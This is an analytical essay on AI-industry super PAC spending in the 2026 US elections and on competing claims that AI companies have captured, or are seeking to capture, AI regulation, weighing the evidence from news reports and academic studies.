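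Bores lost on June 23 to Micah Lasher, another member of the Assembly. The day before, Piper (2026) published an opinion piece, *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC*, which argued that the crypto playbook doesn't work for AI and noted that Bores had gained support since the attacks began. His loss undercuts the headline but doesn't refute the observation about his support, since he may have gained from the publicity and still finished behind. He later told The Intercept that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

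The filings show what each side bought, but not whether Leading the Future's spending contributed to Bores' defeat. Judging that would require knowing how he would have done without the attacks, and also without the millions spent on his behalf. On the day Bores lost, Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah known for AI safety bills, won his primary, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). In November, Tech Policy Press had quoted Fiefia and another legislator calling the super PAC money a "significant escalation".

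### Wins in the primaries, losses in November

By July, Leading the Future and Public First, two networks with opposing aims, had each won more than 90% of their decided races. Of the 28 candidates Leading the Future had backed, 25 had won their primaries, Jesse Jackson Jr. had lost his, and two had not yet faced voters, CNBC reported. Public First had backed candidates in 11 races, and only Bores had lost.

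That can happen because they mostly backed different people, and mostly people who were likely to win. Hoyle, Menendez and Torres were all incumbents, and incumbents rarely lose primaries. Backing favorites may well be worth the money to a donor who wants grateful members of Congress, but their wins don't show that the donor can decide elections or that voters share the donor's views on AI.

The ads further weaken that second inference. The Texas Tribune found that American Mission's ad for Chris Gober, a Republican candidate in Texas, never explicitly mentioned AI, so voters who chose him after seeing it had not been asked about AI policy. The Nation described the same pattern across the industry's super PACs. The polls that Hendrix compared gave the groups good reason to talk about other issues.

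Competitive races are a better test, and the network spent relatively little on them. In July, Axios had suggested that the biggest spending might be still to come. But according to Sledge, by October 26 Leading the Future had spent only $7.4 million on the general election and had reported $34 million in the bank. Contested general election races had received 5% of all the AI super PACs' direct spending. Sledge attributed this to the groups changing tactics after a backlash in both parties. They may also have preferred to keep a large reserve, visible to legislators in the filings, for the next fight.

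Sledge also found that Leading the Future had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog group alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules. Leading the Future did not respond to The Intercept's request for comment. Whether or not this was legal, readers learn much less from a filing when it names a company with no history.

The AI super PACs lost their largest bet of the general election, in South Carolina, on November 3, and most of the Republicans they had backed also lost, according to Stan (2026) in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". Public First is not a neutral judge, and its reasoning has the same flaw as boasting about the primaries. The president's party usually loses ground in midterm elections, so a Republican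 in a close race in 2026 could have lost for many reasons unrelated to AI.

White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, reported the morning after the election that the side backed by crypto and AI super PACs had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called so far. The groups had spent $74.7 million on the losing side of those races and $28.3 million on the winning side. These election-night figures need to be read with care. Her longer account, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026), concluded that the groups had gone undefeated only "in races they were always going to win".

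White counted AI and crypto spending together, and most of that $103 million was probably crypto money. Eight days before the vote, Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election, and spending everything left in its accounts would have brought that total to about $41 million. White found that nearly three-quarters of the combined money went to competitive races, compared with Sledge's figure of 5% for AI groups alone. Her results seriously weaken the idea that this kind of spending wins close elections, but they are less informative about Leading the Future, which mostly avoided close races.

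### Whether the money changed how legislators behave

The super PACs' win rate is a poor measure of their success if they mainly want to influence other politicians. White told Michigan Public before the New York primary that electing Bores, who would be one junior congressman, was unlikely to change AI law much, and that a major aim of the super PACs was "sending a message to other candidates". Brendan Fischer of the Campaign Legal Center, a nonprofit that works on campaign finance law, told Transformer that a few megadonors were using their "financial firepower to pressure candidates and officeholders in both parties".

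This is the most worrying claim about the network and also the hardest to check, because legislators don't file reports when they decide not to sponsor a bill. Paul Jorgensen, who researches campaign finance at the University of Texas Rio Grande Valley, told The Texas Tribune that the spending "will certainly have an effect" on votes in Congress, but "certainly" is too strong. Tiffany Muller of End Citizens United, a group that campaigns against big money in politics, told the same newspaper that AI-aligned super PACs were "following signals" when they chose races. If she is right, they pick candidates who already tend to agree with them, and those candidates may later vote with the industry without the money having changed their minds.

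The RAISE Act shows how hard it is to separate deterrence from ordinary lobbying. Transformer reported that Governor Kathy Hochul was considering a weaker version of the bill while Leading the Future was campaigning against its sponsor, and she signed a weaker version in December 2025. The timing fits either explanation. The final law was closer to California's SB 53, which a governor would want if she took the complaint about a patchwork of state laws seriously.

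Some evidence suggests that politicians drew the opposite lesson. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 federal and gubernatorial races with campaign ads on tech accountability, compared with two ads mentioning Big Tech from 2020 to 2024. In North Carolina, one ad attacked the Republican Laurie Buckhout for having an AI super PAC's support. Tech Oversight is an advocacy group that wants Democrats to keep using this message, and it published its count before the votes were in, so the count isn't evidence that the ads worked. But campaigns usually test a message before they pay to broadcast it, and many evidently thought that criticizing the industry was worth the risk of provoking it.

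Some of the warnings in Tech Policy Press's November roundup held up better than others. The spending was a "significant escalation". The David and Goliath comparison fits the Bores race poorly, since both sides had millions, but it fits Meta's state committees better. Congress's next vote on preemption will be a fairer test of deterrence. Researchers could compare members whom Leading the Future supported with similar members it ignored, if they also account for what each had said about state AI laws before the spending began.

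## Whether the industry's influence amounts to regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry's influence causes regulation to serve the industry instead of the public. Anyone who alleges it has to show that the industry influenced policymakers, that the resulting policy favored the industry, and that the public lost by it. Lobbying alone shows only an attempt at influence. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), an early attempt to apply the idea to AI, points out that some industry participation is desirable, because companies know things about their systems that officials need to learn. It isn't capture when a company talks Congress out of a badly drafted rule, or when Congress writes a bad law with no help from industry.

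The economist George Stigler set out the classic theory of regulatory capture in 1971. In his model, established firms ask for strict regulation, such as a licensing requirement, because it keeps new competitors out. Later scholars extended the term to firms that weaken or prevent rules. As a result, critics of the AI industry use it to accuse companies of escaping regulation, while critics of AI safety laws use it to accuse companies of asking for regulation.

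### The charge in Tech Policy Press

In the perspective *America's AI Governance Crisis Is a Democracy Crisis*, Laura MacCleery (2026) blamed "our captured politics" for the failure to regulate tech. MacCleery is a policy director at UnidosUS, a Latino civil rights organization, and has worked on auto safety and campaign finance rules.

MacCleery's best evidence comes from Colorado, which passed the first comprehensive state law on AI. She wrote that more than 150 industry lobbyists had apparently worked to gut the law, and that it had lost its duty of care, its ban on algorithmic discrimination and its impact assessments. The case comes close to meeting all three conditions, since people whom an algorithm wrongly rejects for a job or a loan would bear the loss. But The American Prospect (2026), in an article dated the same day, still said the law included protections against algorithmic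 discrimination, so MacCleery may have been describing a rewrite that wasn't yet final.

On campaign money, she cited an analysis that found 300 billionaires and their families gave 19% of all contributions in the 2024 federal elections. That figure covers donors from every industry, so it is stronger evidence about American politics in general than about AI.

MacCleery also argued that companies control the information regulators would need. She quoted Meta's admission in an internal memo that its product "exploits weaknesses in the human psychology". The example comes from social media, but the problem is at least as serious for AI, because officials who can't test a model themselves have to rely on the company that built it.

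She called competition with China a "perpetual excuse" for avoiding rules. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* presents research by its author and three colleagues, who traced how tech companies used the idea of a race in newspaper ads, white papers and congressional hearings to argue for military partnerships and lighter regulation, among other things. This is good evidence that the industry promoted the idea, but weaker evidence that politicians got it from the industry, since many had their own reasons to worry about China. The same idea also justifies export controls, which cost Nvidia sales.

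*Unmasking Big Tech's AI Policy Playbook* (Bąk, 2024) describes similar persuasion aimed at policymakers in the Global South. According to Bąk, tech leaders warn these countries that regulation will stifle their own innovators, and some leaders use the term "open source" misleadingly. Such warnings lead to capture only if a government then drops rules that its public needed.

Critics also point to staff who move between government and industry. The Revolving Door Project's *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (2026) follows people who left the Biden administration for AI companies. Officials who hope for such a job may be lenient toward a future employer. But that administration wrote the limits on chips and models that companies lobbied to remove, so taking an industry job is weak evidence that an official favored the industry while in government.

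These opinions are the authors' own, but Tech Policy Press takes an active editorial role. In 2025 it ran a series with the research institute Data & Society on how tech billionaires and authoritarian leaders use AI to "advance anti-democratic agendas", and Hendrix (2025) interviewed four contributors in *Interrogating Tech Power and Democratic Crisis*. Someone can share the editors' concern about concentrated power without believing that companies have captured AI regulation.

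The staff reporting is more restrained. Tech Policy Press' *California Becomes Frontline in Battle Over AI Companions* (2025), a podcast episode about Lima-Strong's reporting, called the fight over two chatbot bills a "lobbying brawl between consumer advocates and tech industry groups". Newsom vetoed the stricter bill, as the industry wanted, but whether the public lost depends on how well the bill would have worked.

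### Two studies of how capture happens

Most information about corporate influence is private, so Wei and colleagues asked people who had seen it firsthand. They conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks and advocacy groups. None of them worked at the time for a company that develops general-purpose AI models. The lead author showed them a table of ways industry can influence policy and asked which were most relevant to AI.

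Agenda-setting, or shaping which problems and solutions policymakers consider, came up in 15 of the 17 interviews. Direct advocacy came up in 13, influence over academics in 10, and control of information in 9. Most experts feared that capture would produce weak rules or none, the opposite of Stigler's model.

However, most of the interviewees did not think that companies had already captured US AI policy. They also disagreed about what regulation is for. Between them they named 14 goals, and only preventing harm came up in more than half of the interviews. People who disagree about what the public needs will also disagree about whether a policy harmed the public.

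The interviews took place before Trump returned to office and before Leading the Future existed, so the experts' judgment of US policy may no longer hold. The table may also have prompted some answers. The counts are best read as a record of which kinds of influence well-placed people had noticed by early 2024.

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, relied on news coverage instead. They listed 27 mechanisms in five categories, from lobbying and bribery to "hyping technologies", based partly on research into the tobacco, oil and drug industries. They then labeled 100 news articles. Researchers had shared 25 in a private discussion forum, and the other 75 were Reuters stories published around the time of the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France and the negotiations over the EU's AI Act.

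The paper identified 249 instances of the mechanisms in 100 articles. Only 11 articles, all from Reuters, contained none. The most common categories were influence over public discourse and evasion of the law. The most frequent justification, which appeared in 16 articles, was that regulation stifles innovation.

These numbers measure what journalists report, which can differ greatly from what companies do. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the forum articles but only 3% of the Reuters stories. The researchers chose the forum articles because they concerned capture, while a news agency covering a summit mostly writes about speeches and announcements. Routine lobbying rarely makes news, and a private meeting does so only if someone talks about it. The companies' own disclosures show that lobbying is more common than the 3% would suggest.

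The labels also required a lot of judgment. Two people read each article separately. They chose identical mechanisms for 21 articles and had none in common for 35, then settled their differences by discussion. Some of the mechanisms also don't fit the ordinary meaning of capture very well. For example, a company that ignores copyright law may be doing something wrong without influencing the law or the people who enforce it.

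Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs or what effect it has, but they conclude that policymakers should treat it as an emergency. Their list of mechanisms can help researchers know what to look for, but calling capture an emergency requires evidence about outcomes, which they didn't collect.

The paper also discusses industry funding of research and notes that big tech companies sponsor the conference series where it was presented. The researchers' own lab receives money from the MacArthur Foundation, which also funds Tech Policy Press. The publication and one of the main studies of its subject therefore share a funder, though the foundation isn't a regulated company.

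### Safety rules as a form of capture

The R Street Institute, a think tank that favors free markets, argues that AI safety laws are themselves likely to produce regulatory capture. It applies economist Bruce Yandle's "Bootleggers and Baptists" theory. Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers supported them because they could sell more illegal alcohol. The institute compares safety advocates to the Baptists and large AI companies to the bootleggers.

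Advocates persuade lawmakers that AI is dangerous, and large companies then use their expertise and contacts to shape the rules. The two groups don't have to conspire, and the advocates can be entirely sincere. Compliance has fixed costs, so it burdens small firms more. A $2 million audit would be trivial for Google but could close a startup. According to R Street, intense competition gives large companies a motive to want that burden on smaller firms. It reports that five or six companies have traded the technical lead, with another ten close behind, and that quality-adjusted prices have fallen by about 80% since 2023.

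That is a reasonable account of why a company might seek strict rules. But R Street does not identify an AI law that has actually protected large companies in this way, and many of them have behaved differently from what the theory predicts. The AI Now Institute points out in *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* that Altman went from asking Congress for rules to lobbying against one in only fifteen months. Google, OpenAI and Meta all wanted state laws overridden.

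Anthropic fits the theory better because it is a leading developer that does ask for regulation, and David Sacks has repeatedly accused it of regulatory capture. In October 2025, while still at the White House, he wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Amodei rebutted the claim and aligned himself with Vice President JD Vance (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). That was slightly awkward because Vance had suggested in February 2025 that AI companies asking for regulation might be trying to crush future competitors (Platformer, *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*).

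Sacks elaborated in March 2026, objecting that Anthropic wanted companies to get Washington's permission before releasing models or selling chips abroad, but he allowed that its motives might be ideological, according to the conservative site MRC Free Speech America (2026). This concession makes his argument look more like R Street's, which is that sincere people can still produce rules that protect large companies.

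Amodei gave his fullest answer in August. Fortune (2026) reported him as saying that Anthropic tries "very hard to make proposals that disadvantage (slow down) frontier AI companies", and that whether regulation leads to capture depends on the content of the regulation. He is surely right on the second point, because a rule that applies only to the largest developers can't burden a startup it doesn't cover. The state laws in California and New York put their main duties on those developers.

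In October, Sacks wrote that an "Anthropic-written" bill was circulating in Congress and would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). The bill would treat a model as frontier if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Sacks said that some of its ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies. His objection is a good one because startups will cross a fixed threshold as computing gets cheaper, but Congress could fix this by raising the threshold over time or exempting companies with low revenue.

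The following month Amodei proposed legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing and let the government block risky training. Axios reported that Sacks called this "regulatory capture" too. The label adds little on its own, because a power to block training could protect established companies if officials used it against newcomers, but it could also stop Anthropic's most valuable projects.

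Sacks's alternative is for companies to restrain themselves. Saunders (2026) recounts in *AIPolitics 29* that when Amodei called for a slowdown in September, Sacks told the leading developers to go ahead and slow down, and to stop pretending they needed permission. Sacks said in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* that worry about AI was "becoming a panic". His challenge to the developers is a fair test of sincerity up to a point, but a company that slows down alone may lose customers to one that doesn't, which is the usual reason for wanting a law that binds them all.

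Some people see the accusation of capture as an industry tactic. *Reverse regulatory capture*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses that phrase for companies that complain of capture to avoid regulation. Wei and colleagues also doubted the sincerity of some corporate accusers, including Andreessen Horowitz. A self-interested accuser can still be right, and suspicion of Anthropic isn't confined to opponents of regulation. Noah (2026) argued in the New Republic article *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way* that the government should regulate AI but shouldn't leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

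In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, published by Tech Policy Press, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) discussed a proposal from Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, for an industry self-regulator modeled on FINRA, which oversees US stockbrokers. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella praised the idea, while Mark Zuckerberg reportedly told Trump in a private call that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea. Ramzanali and Lenhart objected that FINRA works only because it enforces laws passed by Congress and a government agency supervises it.

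They want Congress to create an expert agency that would promote competition and require safety testing. The competition mandate responds to the worry that regulation would protect large companies, which safety rules alone would not do. The proposal conflicts with R Street's preferred solution, in which competing private bodies would set and enforce standards. R Street offers credit-rating agencies as a model, an odd choice given that they gave top ratings to many of the mortgage securities that collapsed in 2008. But an expert agency could be captured too, since the theory of regulatory capture was originally about government agencies.

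Ramzanali and Lenhart also described how the Trump administration has regulated AI without new laws. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models. It lifted the restriction within weeks, after informal negotiations. Outsiders can't easily tell from such a deal whether the company resolved the government's security concerns or just had enough influence to get its way.

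### What the Senate vote shows about both charges

The Senate's 99 to 1 vote against the moratorium on state AI laws is evidence against the claim that the industry has captured Congress. The companies that wanted preemption had influence, since the House had already passed a moratorium, but they didn't get the policy. In March 2026, The American Prospect still described the administration's push for preemption as unsuccessful.

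A company can have much more influence over one part of government than another, so one defeat doesn't rule out capture elsewhere. The White House kept pursuing the same goal by executive order, and in its March framework it asked Congress to preempt state laws and not create a new regulator. The vote margin may also exaggerate the opposition, because senators have little reason to support a provision once it is clearly going to fail.

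Sacks's version of the charge fits the result slightly better, but only if Anthropic represents the whole industry. Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, had opposed the ten-year moratorium, and the vote preserved the state laws that Sacks blames on Anthropic. However, Republican governors and consumer groups also opposed the moratorium for their own reasons, and the vote would probably have gone the same way if Anthropic had said nothing.

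The theory of bootleggers and Baptists fits less well, since most of the supposed bootleggers were on the other side. R Street could reply that large companies dislike fifty sets of rules but would welcome a single strict set of federal rules that kept competitors out. The Senate vote can't test that claim, because the moratorium would have blocked state rules without replacing them with a federal licensing system.
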